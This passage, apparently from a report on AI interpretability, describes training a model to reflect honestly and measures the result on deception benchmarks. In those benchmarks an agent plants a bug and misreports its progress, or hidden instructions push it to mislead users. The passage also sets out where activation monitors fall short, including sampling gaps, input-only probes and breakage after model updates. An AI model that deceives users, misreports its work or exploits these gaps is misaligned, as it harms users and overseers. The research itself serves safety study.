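The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start tasks from ten thousand prompts, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku wrote the target answers with principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context, but the researchers removed the principles from the final training examples. They trained only on the answers, not on the actions that came before them.

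The researchers tested the result without any reflection questions. In one benchmark, an agent that failed to find a software bug and planted one must report its progress. In the other, hidden instructions tell the model to deceive a user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to obtain a larger fee. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure or refusal to 1 for outright deception. The researchers also removed the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent after training.

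| Benchmark | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted-bug benchmark, removing the directions reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03 and left the original model's score unchanged. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on the implanted concepts.

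On the other benchmark, the ablation shrank the gap between the models only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement must depend on something else. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, more than half of the original gap, but this overstates the effect because the ablation made the original model more deceptive too. The researchers chose the words by examining activations on the benchmark prompts, so removing the same directions on new tasks would be a stronger test.

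### Reliability, access and cost

Anthropic is putting more effort into such uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift from explaining whole networks towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

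Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and autoencoders for several open models, but outsiders can't use these to check the findings on Claude because its weights are closed. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that some proposals, including one in Massachusetts, would give independent auditors advance access to models, but that too few people have the necessary skills. That access would have to include the activations, since an auditor can't run a swap or an ablation through a chat window.

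Privacy protections also limit the evidence. Google's researchers removed personal details from the traffic they used, and Anthropic measured test awareness in conversations that users had agreed to share for training. These precautions are sensible, but the remaining data may differ from ordinary use, and outside researchers can't rerun the analyses on the same conversations.

The compute required depends heavily on the tool. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer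 transcripts. Training such an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

Auditors therefore have to sample from long conversations, and they can miss the important part. In the blackmail test, the 50-token sample showed test awareness less often than Claude's written reasoning did, because the suspicion occupied only a small part of a long response. When an agent uses tools, a harmless request can also lead to a harmful action many steps later. The Gemini probes read only the input, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could flag a reply partway through.

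Model updates can invalidate earlier results. A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so developers need a new probe and a new threshold for each new model. Natural language autoencoders seem to transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but nobody has studied this carefully. Developers can keep a fixed set of transcripts, interventions and controls to rerun after each update, but they also need to test on new traffic because users and attackers change their behaviour.
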